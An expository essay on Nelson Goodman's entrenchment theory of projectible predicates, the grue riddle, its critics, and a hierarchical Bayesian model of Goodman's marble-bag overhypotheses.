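# Goodman's entrenchment theory of projectible predicates and its critics

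## The riddle of "grue" and why Goodman turned to the history of words

Induction is reasoning from cases people have examined to cases they have not. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) argued that the soundness of such reasoning depends partly on how people have used its words in the past. "Green" supports predictions because people have already used it, or other words for the same things, in many predictions. A predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, and Goodman called this history of use a predicate's entrenchment. The theory fills the book's fourth and last chapter (page numbers follow the fourth edition, of 1983).

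Philosophers have argued over Goodman's problem ever since but have mostly paid little attention to his solution. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that it is perhaps the proposed solution they take least seriously, because a mere history of use seems too accidental to base a logic on. Goodman adopted it after concluding that the more respectable solutions had failed.

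### One set of emeralds, two predictions

Some generalizations gain support from their instances and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives an example of each. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think every man in the room is. Yet both inferences run from "this F is G" to "all Fs are G". Philosophers call the copper generalization lawlike and the other accidental, but it is difficult to say what makes them different.

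Goodman sharpened the difficulty by inventing the word "grue". For some chosen time t, such as midnight tonight, "grue" applies to things examined before t if and only if they are green, and to other things if and only if they are blue (p. 74). A companion word, "bleen", reverses the colours.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

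Suppose a gemmologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all before t, and found every one green. Each is also grue, since it is green and was examined before t. She therefore has a thousand instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if the next emerald is not examined before t, the first hypothesis implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

Examining more emeralds before t would not help her, since each green stone would add one to both tallies. The choice of blue is also arbitrary. If the definition used "red" instead, the same thousand stones would be instances of a generalization that implies the next emerald is red. So if instances always support generalizations, her observations support any prediction about the color of emerald 1,001.

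Something can be grue under Goodman's definition without changing colour at t, though people often assume otherwise. A stone examined before t and found green is grue even if it stays green for ever, and a stone that has always been blue is grue if nobody examines it before t. If all emeralds were grue, some would be green and others blue, and people would happen to have examined only green ones before t, as someone might draw all the green marbles from a jar before touching a blue one.

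The mistake probably comes from a different definition of "grue" that many philosophers use. On this definition, a thing is grue at a given time if it is green then and the time is before t, or if it is blue then and the time is later. A stone that stays grue in this sense does turn from green to blue. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, traces this definition to a 1960 article by Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein, and points out that Goodman adopted it without protest when he answered them. Goodman later wrote, in *Problems and Projects* (1972), that basically the same riddle arises on either definition. That seems right, because on both definitions the same evidence can be extended in two incompatible ways. Which one is the "real" grue matters only to particular proposed solutions.

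### What Goodman wanted from a solution

Solving the riddle doesn't require proof that the next emerald will be green. Goodman thought such proof was impossible and that nobody should attempt it. *The New Riddle of Induction*, chapter 3 of his book, starts from David Hume's observation that a prediction neither reports experience nor follows logically from it. Past events place no logical restriction on future ones, so the next emerald may be blue, or may be something nobody has thought of, and even a good prediction may fail.

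The remaining problem is one of definition. Goodman used "projection" to mean adopting a generalization when some of its instances have turned out true, none has turned out false, and some remain unexamined. He wanted "an accurate and general way of saying" which projections are valid on given evidence (p. 84). Such a definition separates valid projections from invalid ones but does not guarantee that the valid ones will come true.

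Goodman took his standard for judging such a definition from deductive logic (pp. 63–64). We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they yield the deductions we accept on reflection. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but held that the circle is harmless, because the agreement these adjustments produce is all the justification that the rules or the inferences need. He said the same of induction. John Rawls later named the procedure "reflective equilibrium", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it spread well beyond logic under that name.

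On this view, the emerald example shows that the rule that instances support generalizations needs amending, because it yields both the green prediction, which nearly everyone accepts, and the grue prediction, which nearly everyone rejects. The amended rule has to keep the first prediction, exclude the second, and be informative. Saying that valid projections use only "projectible" predicates is uninformative if the only way to recognize a projectible predicate is to ask whether projections using it are valid. Goodman had mocked the existing theory of confirmation for being empty in the same way, saying that it "works where it works" (pp. 81–82). Many philosophers want a justification to do more than describe informatively what we accept, but Goodman did not think it could.

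### Why form and meaning both fail

Goodman was responding to theorists of confirmation, chiefly Carl Hempel, who hoped to define when evidence supports a hypothesis by logical form alone, as logicians define valid deduction. The "grue" example defeats this approach because "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form, and so do the reports of their instances. Any purely formal rule that counts one hypothesis as supported by its instances must therefore count the other as supported too.

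One possible solution is to bar generalizations that mention a particular place or time, which would also rule out the one about the men in the room. Goodman replied that every generalization is equivalent to one that does mention a place or time. For example, "All grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green" (p. 78).

Rudolf Carnap, a logician then building a formal system of inductive logic, looked for a solution in the meanings of predicates instead. Goodman had published an early version of the puzzle in 1946, and Carnap answered it the next year. He proposed that inductive logic admit only "qualitative" predicates and exclude "positional" ones, whose definitions refer to a particular time or place. This rule would exclude "grue", because its definition refers to the time t, but allow "green".

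Goodman had two objections. He did not see how anyone could tell that a predicate is qualitative except by noticing that it behaves well in induction, which was what needed explaining. He also argued that whether a predicate's definition refers to t depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. For them, a thing is green if it is grue and someone examined it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody examined it before t, as the green row of the table above shows. The definition of "blue" is the same with "grue" and "bleen" exchanged. For these speakers, "green" and "blue" are the words whose definitions refer to a time. Goodman concluded that being qualitative is "an entirely relative matter" (p. 80).

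Dorst points out that, given what Goodman was asking for, this symmetry does not quite defeat Carnap's proposal, though readers usually think it does. If the task is only to pick out the predicates we accept, it need not matter that speakers of another language would pick out different ones. We speak English, and in English "grue" is positional and "green" is not. The symmetry would be a problem for someone who wanted Carnap's test to prove that "green" deserves its privilege, because the grue-speakers could offer the same proof for "grue", but Goodman had given up on proofs of that kind.

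The argument needs another step, because the test gives the right verdicts only if English is the starting language, and English is singled out only because we happen to speak it. A defender of Carnap could reply that green is a simpler property than grue, whatever words anyone uses. That is a claim about how the world is divided up, and Fraser MacBride argues that Carnap's first response to the puzzle did rely on a metaphysics. Goodman did not want to rely on one. He published his additional step in 1960, in reply to Barker and Achinstein's article.

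### Pictures of green

Barker and Achinstein granted that the definitions mirror each other but found a difference outside language, in how the two colors can be pictured. A painter can represent green at any date with a single pigment. To represent grue (in their moment-by-moment sense), the painter needs green pigment for times before t and blue pigment for times after. They maintained that this holds even for a painter who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, and they took it to show why we are right to regard "green" as the more projectible word.

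*Positionality and Pictures*, Goodman's reply to Barker and Achinstein, relies on the looseness of the notion of representing. A painter could adopt black and white cross-hatching as the sign for grue, and one picture would then represent every grue thing at every date. If Barker and Achinstein object that people don't normally depict colours this way, their test becomes whether a single picture *of the customary kind* is enough. Goodman said the pictures are then unnecessary, since one might as well observe that ordinary English has a single word for the colour of green things and needs two for the colour of grue things. Why those words are the ordinary ones "depends entirely upon the facts of habit or entrenchment", as he wrote in a passage that Dorst quotes at length.

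This reply to the picture test succeeds. The test separates "green" from "grue" only after someone has ruled out unfamiliar ways of depicting, and the only reason given for ruling them out is that they are unfamiliar. The test therefore depends on habit and is not an alternative to it.

(A shorter answer was available. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) argues that the pair had simply misread the definition, and that their case is irrelevant to "grue" as Goodman defined it. Goodman let the misreading pass and met the argument on its own ground.)

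It is much less clear how far the reply applies beyond pictures. Dorst tries it on a test that Frank Jackson proposed in 1975, which rejects a projection when we know that the examined things would have lacked the projected property had they not been examined. If nobody had examined the thousand emeralds before t, they would still have been green and therefore not grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fails the test. A follower of Goodman can answer that judgements about what would have happened depend on which imagined situations most resemble the actual one, and that grue-speakers would judge resemblance differently, so the test again depends on custom.

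Dorst then extends the strategy to an extreme case. Suppose someone defines the projectible predicates by listing them all. The list works only if its words keep their customary meanings, so it too would count as a disguised appeal to custom. Dorst is not certain that Goodman would have gone so far, and there is good reason not to. "Copper conducts electricity" is true only if "copper" keeps its customary meaning, but it is still a statement about copper. The list depends on custom only for the meanings of its words, as every sentence does, whereas the picture test uses custom to decide which pictures are admissible. The 1960 reply therefore defeats one rival but does not show that every possible rival is entrenchment in disguise.

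It also does little to explain perception. *Prediction and predication* (1993) argues that redefining "green" in terms of "grue" does not establish the symmetry. Goodman needed a way to introduce "grue" without mentioning a time, as one can introduce "green" by holding up a single sample, and the article argues that every attempt to provide one must fail. An obvious answer, which Dorst gives in another context, is that anyone who holds up a green emerald today is also holding up a grue one, so the sample alone cannot settle which word the learner has picked up. But children shown green things very regularly go on to apply the word to green things, and Goodman's reply does not explain why. He wrote in 1972 that a psychological explanation, if anyone found one, would not conflict with his theory, because it would explain how the habits began without changing their role in sorting predictions.

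### Letting the record in

If the proposed tests keep relying on custom, one may as well appeal to it openly, as Goodman does at the start of Chapter 4 (pp. 84–87). Earlier theorists had used only the evidence and the hypothesis, and looked for a relation between them that would hold for "green" and fail for "grue". Goodman thought this restriction unnecessary. Someone who weighs a prediction today also knows which predictions people made before and how those turned out. None of this is further evidence about emeralds, but anyone may use it.

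Goodman knew that his approach resembled an old argument that induction will work in the future because it has worked in the past. That argument fails because it is circular. He answered that the circularity is a problem only for someone trying to show that predictions will come true, or are likely to. He was trying to define which predictions are valid, and for that purpose the record of past predictions is as legitimate a starting point as any other fact.

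Hume had asked how experience leads the mind to expect anything. Goodman instead supposed that people make all sorts of predictions from the beginning, and asked how they come to sort the good from the bad. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever, a difference that neither the form nor the meaning of the predicates could supply. This record does not yet define projectibility, because people have made many bad projections and have never made some good ones. Goodman still had to explain how to get from what people have projected to what is projectible.

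## How the rule decides between conflicting hypotheses

Goodman used the record of past projections only as what Dorst calls a tiebreaker, to decide between two hypotheses that fit everything observed so far but disagree about the rest. The record plays no part in rejecting a hypothesis that observation has already refuted. To apply it, one has to know what to count and when two hypotheses disagree in the relevant way.

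### What counts towards entrenchment

A predicate gains entrenchment only when someone projects a generalization that contains it. "Belongs to my aunt" turns up often in conversation but hardly ever in a generalization that anyone adopts on the basis of its instances, so it has next to no entrenchment. Projections that people could have made but didn't also don't count. Everyone who adopted "all emeralds are green" before t could have adopted "all emeralds are grue" instead, but "grue" gains no entrenchment from that.

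Failed projections count toward a predicate's entrenchment as much as successful ones. Europeans long believed that all swans were white, until they found black swans in Australia. That discovery refuted the generalization, but the many earlier projections of "white" still count toward its entrenchment. The rule excludes refuted hypotheses separately, so there is no need to reduce the entrenchment of their predicates as well.

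Goodman admitted that the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact (pp. 88–89). Dorst is inclined to give the line little weight, partly because Goodman seemed to forget it in his 1960 reply to Barker and Achinstein, where he spoke simply of habit and ordinary language. But the theory is better with the line, because without it there would be a strong case for letting "belongs to my aunt" support predictions merely because people talk about their relatives.

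Strictly speaking, entrenchment belongs to a predicate's extension, the class of all the things it applies to. As Goodman wrote, "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched" (p. 95). The German word "grün" therefore shares the entrenchment of "green", and so would a new word coined tomorrow for exactly the same things. The words need not even be synonyms. If all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" have a single record between them. (New predicates that pick out new classes need separate treatment, which Goodman gave them.)

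Goodman also assessed entrenchment separately for the subject and predicate places in a generalization. In "all emeralds are green", "emerald" is in the subject place and "green" is in the predicate place. A word may have a long history in one place and a short history in the other. One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if it has a much better entrenched term in one place and a term at least as well entrenched in the other. If the first hypothesis has the better entrenched subject and the second has the better entrenched predicate, neither is better entrenched overall.

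The rule decides between conflicting hypotheses only when their predicates differ greatly in entrenchment. People may have projected "green" somewhat more often than "blue", but that is no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. They have projected "green" far more often than "grue", and that difference is clear without exact figures.

Even an exact count of past projections might mislead. The psychologist Elizabeth Shipley argued that their importance and variety matter as well as their number, and Goodman accepted the point. A predicate that a factory inspector has projected ten thousand times, always about the same brand of bolt, could have been projected more often than "conducts electricity" and still be less entrenched, because "conducts electricity" has figured in generalizations about metals, salt solutions and nerves. Shipley's amendment makes the theory more believable, but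 it also makes entrenchment harder to determine by counting, since someone has to judge which projections were important.

### Conflict, overriding and three verdicts

Roughly, two hypotheses conflict when they can't both be right about something. Goodman wanted to avoid the word "can't", because he distrusted explanations that rest on meanings or possibilities. On his definition, two hypotheses conflict if they assign two predicates to the same thing and only one of them in fact applies to it, provided that neither hypothesis follows from the other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict because a green emerald that nobody examines before t is not grue. Without the proviso, a hypothesis could conflict with its own consequences. For example, if one unexamined emerald were blue, it would be coloured but not green, so "all emeralds are green" would conflict with "all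 emeralds are coloured".

Goodman considered only hypotheses that are supported (at least one instance found true), unviolated (none found false) and unexhausted (at least one still undetermined). Among these, one hypothesis overrides another if the two conflict, the first is better entrenched, and the first conflicts with no hypothesis that is even better entrenched. One of the cases below depends on the last condition.

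Goodman's rule (pp. 99–108) sorts hypotheses into three classes. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every such hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden. It is nonprojectible if it conflicts with another hypothesis, both are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

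A hypothesis is unprojectible if a conflicting hypothesis overrides it, and nonprojectible if the conflict is unresolved but further evidence might settle it. These classifications apply at a particular time and can change as people examine more things. They are also presumptive, since Goodman let background knowledge raise or lower a hypothesis's projectibility at a later stage.

### Grund emeralds and gred emerubies

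Four invented words are enough to test the rule. Each applies to things of one kind if they were examined before t and to things of another kind if they were not.

| Word | If examined before t, applies to | Otherwise applies to |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green things | blue things |
| grund | green things | round things |
| gred | green things | red things |
| emeruby | emeralds | rubies |

The first example is "all emeralds are grue". Before t, the gemmologist has examined her thousand emeralds and found them all green. The grue hypothesis and "all emeralds are green" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, but they conflict over the emeralds that nobody will examine before t. They have the same subject, and "green" is far better entrenched than "grue". Since nothing better entrenched conflicts with the green hypothesis, it overrides the grue hypothesis and makes it unprojectible.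 The same reasoning rules out the versions with red or yellow in place of blue.

"All emeralds are grund" is a harder case because it does not obviously conflict with "all emeralds are green", since an emerald can be both green and round. Suppose the gemmologist has recorded the colour of her stones but has no information about their shape. Her thousand green emeralds are all grund, so they support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grund. That hypothesis implies that the remaining emeralds are round, which she has no reason to expect.

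The rule blocks projection of the grund hypothesis because of a different rival. This rival uses a predicate that applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are *not* round. The thousand emeralds support the hypothesis that all emeralds have this property just as well as they support the grund hypothesis. The two hypotheses conflict over every emerald not examined before t, and neither predicate has any significant history of use. The plain hypotheses "all emeralds are round" and "no emeralds are round" can't break the tie, because without information about shape neither has a known instance. Both contrived hypotheses are therefore nonprojectible, which seems right given that there is no evidence about the emeralds' shape.

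Suppose the gemmologist checks the shapes and finds every stone round. "All emeralds are round" becomes a supported hypothesis with a well-entrenched predicate, and it overrides the rival about emeralds that are not round. "All emeralds are grund" then has no remaining rivals and becomes projectible. This is harmless because it now implies only that the unexamined emeralds are round, which the gemmologist already has good reason to believe. Had the stones all been square, "all emeralds are square" would have overridden the grund hypothesis and made it unprojectible. Had they been of mixed shapes, the conflict would have remained unresolved.

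In "all emerubies are green", the odd word is in the subject place. The only emerubies anyone can have examined before t are emeralds, and they were green. The remaining emerubies are rubies, so the hypothesis implies that rubies not examined before t are green. This conflicts with "all rubies are red", which is supported by the many rubies that gemmologists have examined and found red. "Red" and "green" are equally well entrenched in the predicate place, but "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby" in the subject place. The ruby hypothesis therefore overrides the emeruby hypothesis, which is unprojectible. A rule that compared only the predicate places could not decide between the two hypotheses, which is why Goodman needed an account of entrenchment for each place.

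The American philosopher Donald Davidson combined two odd predicates in the hypothesis "All emerubies are gred," which implies that emeralds examined before t are green and that rubies not examined before t are red. We believe both parts. His example suggests that predicates that are not projectible when paired with ordinary ones may be projectible when paired with each other.

How the rule treats this case depends on whether anyone has examined a ruby. Suppose first that nobody has. Then "all rubies are red" has no examined instances and can't override anything. "All emerubies are green" conflicts with "all emerubies are gred" and has the same subject but a far better entrenched predicate. No better entrenched hypothesis can override it, so it overrides the gred hypothesis.

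Then someone examines some rubies before t and finds them red. These rubies aren't emerubies, because a ruby is an emeruby only if nobody examines it before t. They are not instances of the gred hypothesis, but they still affect whether it is projectible. "All rubies are red" now has support, conflicts with "all emerubies are green" and is better entrenched. The green hypothesis therefore no longer meets the last condition for overriding, so it can't override the gred hypothesis. "All rubies are red" also overrides the other rivals, such as "all emerubies are grue". Since all its rivals are now overridden, "all emerubies are gred" becomes projectible.

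Goodman accepted this result, and he was right to. Once the evidence includes red rubies, the hypothesis predicts only red rubies, as the ordinary hypothesis does. Someone who adopts it expresses a sensible expectation in a perverse way. The case also shows that poor entrenchment disqualifies a hypothesis only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one. Saying that a hypothesis is projectible when its predicates are well entrenched is therefore a simplification, though a natural one. Dorst summarizes the theory this way and marks the summary as rough.

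However, all the known instances of "all emerubies are gred" are green emeralds, and a green emerald is no reason to think that an unexamined ruby is red. The red rubies provide that reason. Goodman originally asked which generalizations gain support from their instances. In this case the rule identifies something slightly different, a generalization that is safe to adopt given everything known.

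The example shows that overriding needs its last condition, because a defeated hypothesis should not be able to defeat others. But the condition can give the wrong result in longer chains. Suppose four hypotheses are ranked from best to worst entrenched, and each conflicts only with its neighbours. The first overrides the second, so the second can't override the third. The third then has no effective opponent above it and ought to override the fourth. But it still conflicts with the better-entrenched second hypothesis, so as the definition is worded, it overrides nothing.

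Goodman dealt with this in a note, where he said the definition can be generalized so that a hypothesis is overridden if it is at the bottom of a chain that has an even number of members and can't be extended upwards. The fourth hypothesis is then overridden, but the third is not.

### From three rules to one

Goodman reduced the three rules in the book's first edition to two and then, in the third edition of 1973, to the single rule above. He credited Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, with whom he had published *An Improvement in the Theory of Projectibility* in 1970, and acknowledged counterexamples by Howard Kahane.

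In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Kahane tried to refute the theory when, as he noted, very little had been written about it. He offered one kind of counterexample against the theory as a whole and another against particular parts that he considered vital. Ackermann responded to the criticisms in *Projecting Unprojectibles* (1966), and Kahane answered him in *Reply to Ackermann* (1967).

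If a particular clause gives the wrong result, Goodman can change it, as his own account of justification requires. An objection to the whole theory would have to show that no amendment could help, for example because two hypotheses differ in merit even though their predicates have the same history.

Goodman's theory got shorter as he amended it in response to criticism, which is some evidence that he was not simply adding exceptions to save it. A theory that survives only by adding exceptions explains little. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath (1978), a later critic, granted that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory "ingeniously against repeated and varied attacks", before raising a further obstacle to applying it.

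### Does the rule require knowing that nothing conflicts?

The longest of these disputes began in 1974, when Andrzej Zabludowski published *Concerning a Fiction about How Facts Are Forecast*. Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied between 1975 and 1977, and others joined in, one of them with *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975). Zabludowski was still arguing his case in 1982. Dorst thinks critics seldom argue rigorously against Goodman's theory, but he makes an exception for these attacks, calling them ingenious and the rebuttals "equally brilliant".

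In a note added to the 1983 edition, Goodman distinguishes not assuming that hypotheses conflict from assuming that they do not. His rule requires only the first. The difference is easiest to see from a difficulty that the definition of conflict creates for ordinary hypotheses.

The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are hard" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and "green" and "hard" are both well entrenched. Although nobody regards the hypotheses as rivals, they conflict by Goodman's definition if some unexamined emerald is hard but not green. They then assign that emerald two predicates of which only one applies, and neither hypothesis follows from the other. Neither is much better entrenched, so neither overrides the other. If nothing else overrides them, both are nonprojectible.

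It seems to follow that before calling "all emeralds are green" projectible, the gemmologist must make sure that no such stone exists, which would require knowing that every hard emerald is green. Since emeralds are hard, this is the same generalization she is deciding whether to adopt. People could then use the rule to approve a prediction only if they already knew it was true, so the rule would be useless for induction. The same problem would arise for almost any sound generalization, since almost all have an equally respectable companion that could be paired with them in this way.

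Goodman's distinction removes the demand. The gemmologist has no reason to assume that there is a hard emerald that isn't green, and she doesn't assume it, so she has no conflict to resolve and "all emeralds are green" stands. She need not assume that there is no such stone either. But she does take the "green" and "grue" hypotheses to conflict. Anyone who understands the definition of "grue", and who accepts that nothing is both green and blue all over, can see that the two hypotheses imply incompatible colours for an emerald first examined after t, even without knowing which colour is correct.

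This answers the difficulty well. Goodman never promised that valid predictions would come true, so he is entitled to a rule that people can apply without knowing the future. If a hard emerald that isn't green turns up, it will violate the hypothesis, and the verdict will change.

But the answer makes the rule depend on more than a record of past projections. The gemmologist treats green and grue as rivals because she accepts that nothing is both green and blue all over. If she doesn't hold this true by definition (and Goodman disliked that kind of explanation), it is a generalization about coloured things, which people have adopted after examining only some of them. She has to accept it already before she can use the rule to identify any conflict between hypotheses.

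Goodman could accept this, since on his account nobody starts without predictions. But it means that someone who had only the evidence and a perfect record of every past projection could not work out which hypotheses are projectible. They would also need some beliefs about which predicates exclude each other, which the record alone would not supply.

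## How new predicates and background knowledge enter

A rule that ranks hypotheses by the past use of their predicates seems bound to favour old words, yet science often advances by inventing new ones. Charcoal, graphite and diamond look nothing alike, and no word grouped them until chemists recognized all three as carbon in the late eighteenth century. "Carbon" had no record of past use at that point, whereas "gemstone" had one thousands of years long. The charge of conservatism is strongest when the old classification is mistaken, because its past projections grouped things wrongly but all still count in its favour.

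Goodman held that an acceptable rule must not exclude new predicates such as "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" (p. 97), and his theory provides several ways to admit them.

### Sharing a record and inheriting one

The easiest case is a new word for an old class. Entrenchment belongs to extensions, so the twentieth-century phrase "element with atomic number 79" is as entrenched as "gold", which has been projected since ancient times. But chemists had to learn by induction that all gold has that atomic number, including gold nobody has tested. They therefore had to accept a generalization containing the new phrase before they could know that it shared the entrenchment of "gold". The word "carbon" could not inherit entrenchment this way, because no earlier word had applied to exactly the same things.

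Dorst raises a more general difficulty about applying the theory. To know which classes are entrenched, we have to know which classes people were talking about. Samples don't settle this, since the green ones are also grue. Verbal explanations don't either, because they use other general terms open to the same doubt. If earlier speakers' "green" applied to the grue things, then "grue" has been the entrenched predicate all along. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. The doubt affects every theory stated in words, but it is a bigger problem for Goodman's than for most, since the appeal of relying on the record of past use was that anyone could look it up.

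Goodman added inheritance to handle classes that really are new (pp. 106–119). Suppose someone draws a few marbles from bag B and finds them red. She also draws a few red marbles from "zig A", where a zig is a haphazard selection of marbles, perhaps one from a drawer in Leeds, another from a museum and so on. Nobody has projected "marble in bag B" or "marble in zig A" before, so "all the marbles in bag B are red" and "all the marbles in zig A are red" are equally entrenched, and both may well pass the basic rule. But the red marbles from the bag seem to give a better reason to expect the rest to be red than those from the zig do.

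Goodman explained the difference by appealing to predicates that apply to classes. "Bagful of marbles" applies to the class of marbles in bag B, among others, which makes it a parent of "marble in bag B". "Zigful of marbles" is likewise a parent of "marble in zig A". People have made many projections about bagfuls and none about zigfuls, so "marble in bag B" inherits some entrenchment and "marble in zig A" inherits practically none. Inheritance mainly serves to separate predicates whose own records of projection are about equal. A new predicate with a well-entrenched parent ranks above a new predicate without one, but inheritance doesn't make it as entrenched as a predicate that people have projected for centuries.

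Hyder (2021), in *Naturalism, pragmatism and historical epistemology*, argues that this device fails in real science. His example is seaborgium, an element that has hardly ever existed and whose name has hardly ever been used in a prediction. On his reconstruction of the theory, "carbon" takes over the entrenchment of older words such as "coal" and passes some of it up to "element of the periodic table", which passes some down to "seaborgium". Hyder thinks the theory "collapses under its own weight" when Goodman tries to spread entrenchment through such a network.

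But Goodman doesn't need most of this network. On his definitions "carbon" gets nothing from "coal", because the two words have different extensions and "coal" applies to lumps of stuff, not to classes. Nor does entrenchment have to rise from "carbon" to "element". Chemists have projected "element" directly, for instance in the generalization that every element has its own characteristic spectrum. In this use the word applies to whole classes of atoms, including the class of all seaborgium atoms, so it is a parent of "seaborgium" and a single step of inheritance is enough. (Hyder also takes entrenchment to come only from successful predictions, whereas Goodman counted the failures too.)

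### What other bags show about this one

Inheritance uses only the record of past projections. Goodman also needed a way for background evidence to count, and his example again uses marbles. Bag B is in a stack of bags, stack S, and someone has emptied several of the others. One held only red marbles, another only white and another only black. None of these marbles came from bag B, so none is an instance of "all the marbles in bag B are red". But anyone who knows what the other bags held will treat a single red marble from bag B as much stronger evidence for that hypothesis.

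The other bags matter because they support a different hypothesis, "every bagful of marbles in stack S is uniform in colour". Its first predicate applies to the class of marbles in bag B, and its second applies to the class of red things. Each is therefore a parent of the corresponding predicate in the hypothesis about bag B, so Goodman called the hypothesis about the stack an overhypothesis of the one about the bag. The bag of white marbles is an instance of this overhypothesis, so it indirectly supports a prediction about red marbles.

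An overhypothesis adds more when it is better supported, more projectible and more specific. Twenty uniform bags give it more support than two. An overhypothesis about this stack adds more than one about containers in general, because this stack may be unlike other containers.

Overhypotheses can also make a hypothesis less projectible. If the emptied bags had all held a mixture of colours, they would have supported "every bagful of marbles in stack S is mixed in colour". The direct evidence from bag B, a few red marbles, would be unchanged, and the hypothesis that the rest are red would still be supported and unviolated, but it would be much less projectible. Hypotheses that pass the basic rule can therefore still differ in how projectible they are, which is why Goodman called the rule's results presumptive.

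Without some restriction, though, almost anything could count as background knowledge. Goodman invented the word "bagleet", which applies only to naval fleets and to the bagful of marbles in bag B. If every fleet anyone has seen is uniform in colour, each one supports "every bagleet is uniform in colour". That is an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in bag B are red", so the colours of fleets would seem to be evidence about the marbles.

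Plenty of fleets may support the overhypothesis, but it is useless because it isn't projectible. Nobody has projected "bagleet", and it has no parent predicate with a significant record of projection, so the overhypothesis lends almost no projectibility to the hypotheses under it. This is the "grue" problem one level up, and Goodman answers it the same way.

This answer may lead to a regress, because the effect of an overhypothesis depends on how projectible it is, which may depend on overhypotheses of its own, perhaps about stacks of bags. Goodman argued that the regress soon ends, because people have projected fairly few predicates of classes, and fewer still of classes of classes. One therefore reaches a hypothesis with no projectible overhypothesis above it, and its projectibility then depends on the entrenchment of its own predicates. The definition of a parent predicate doesn't limit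 the number of levels, so the argument relies on a fact about what people have projected. Goodman can rely on that fact because, on his theory, a level that nobody has used adds nothing to projectibility.

### A probability model of the bags

Goodman did not quantify any of this. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) turned the marble example into a quantitative theory of learning. They use "overhypothesis" more loosely than Goodman did, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

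Their model has three levels. The bottom level gives the proportions of colours in each bag. The middle level describes the bags as a group, by the overall share of each colour and by a number, *a*, that measures how mixed the individual bags tend to be. A small *a* means that most bags are nearly all one colour. The top level is the learner's fixed expectation about *a* before seeing any marbles.

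Suppose that there are two colours, red and white, equally common overall, and that the learner already knows a. If r of the n marbles drawn from a bag were red, the model implies that the chance of red on the next draw is

(r + 0.5a) / (n + a)

In effect, the formula adds imaginary draws to the real ones, a in total and half of them red. After one red draw, the chance that the next marble is red is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95, if a is 0.1, and 6/11, or about 0.55, if a is 10. One red marble is therefore strong evidence about the next in a stack of uniform bags, but weak evidence in a stack of mixed ones, where even ten red marbles in a row raise the chance only to 0.75. Bag B and zig A plausibly differ in the same way, so red draws support both hypotheses but support the one about the bag much faster.

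In the full model, the learner infers the value of a from the other bags, so evidence about them affects its predictions about this one. Kemp and colleagues simulated a learner that had seen twenty bags, ten with only white marbles and ten with only black. After drawing one marble from a new bag, this learner expected about 99 per cent of the bag's marbles to match it. A simpler learner, for which the value of a was fixed at 1, expected 75 per cent, as the formula gives, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags had held.

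People seem to reason in a similar way. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and colleagues published in 1983, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe on a Pacific island. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but that far fewer were obese, and many explained that members of a tribe are alike in colour but not in weight. The model reproduces this pattern.

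It also makes Goodman's first factor, the amount of support, more precise. With 64 draws, the best way to learn that bags in general are uniform in colour is to draw two marbles from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gives a lot of information about those bags but little about the rest. Drawing one from each of 64 bags gives no information about uniformity, because testing it requires comparing marbles from the same bag. The support for an overhypothesis therefore depends on how the observations are spread across the classes as well as on their number.

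The paper's discussion of features the learner has never met is its most useful part for assessing the charge of conservatism. If the first marble from a new bag is green, and no earlier bag held a green one, a learner who has accepted that each bag is uniform in colour will expect the rest to be green. A learner who has learned only that each bag is all white or all black will not know what to expect.

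Kemp and colleagues apply the same idea to an experiment with toddlers by Linda Smith and colleagues (2002). The children, 17 months old at the start, learned invented names for four kinds of object from two examples of each, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. Eight weeks later the children saw an object of a new kind and had to pick another of the same kind from three candidates. They chose the one with the matching shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repetition, although children of that age don't normally favour shape in this test. One example of a new kind was enough because of what they had learned about other kinds. (Children who had the same training without the names did not generalise to new kinds, which the model doesn't predict.) Experience with old classifications can therefore make it easier to project a new one, contrary to what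 the charge of conservatism suggests.

Unlike Goodman, Kemp and colleagues deal with the regress by supplying the expectation at the top level of the model. They hope that, with enough levels, this expectation will be simple enough to be innate. They don't claim that overhypotheses can arise without prior assumptions.

They also supply the colours, so the model does not by itself exclude "grue". Suppose the bags hold green and blue marbles, and someone records the draws as "grue" and "bleen". Before t, every bag of green marbles is a bag of grue ones, so the bags are as uniform as before and a is as small. After one green marble from a new bag, the formula still gives 0.95, but this is now the chance that the next marble is grue. If nobody examines that marble before t, the model is predicting that it will be blue. Because the arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, the choice between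 them has to be made on other grounds before the learning starts. Entrenchment is one possible basis, since people have often projected "uniform in colour" and have never projected its counterpart for grue and bleen.

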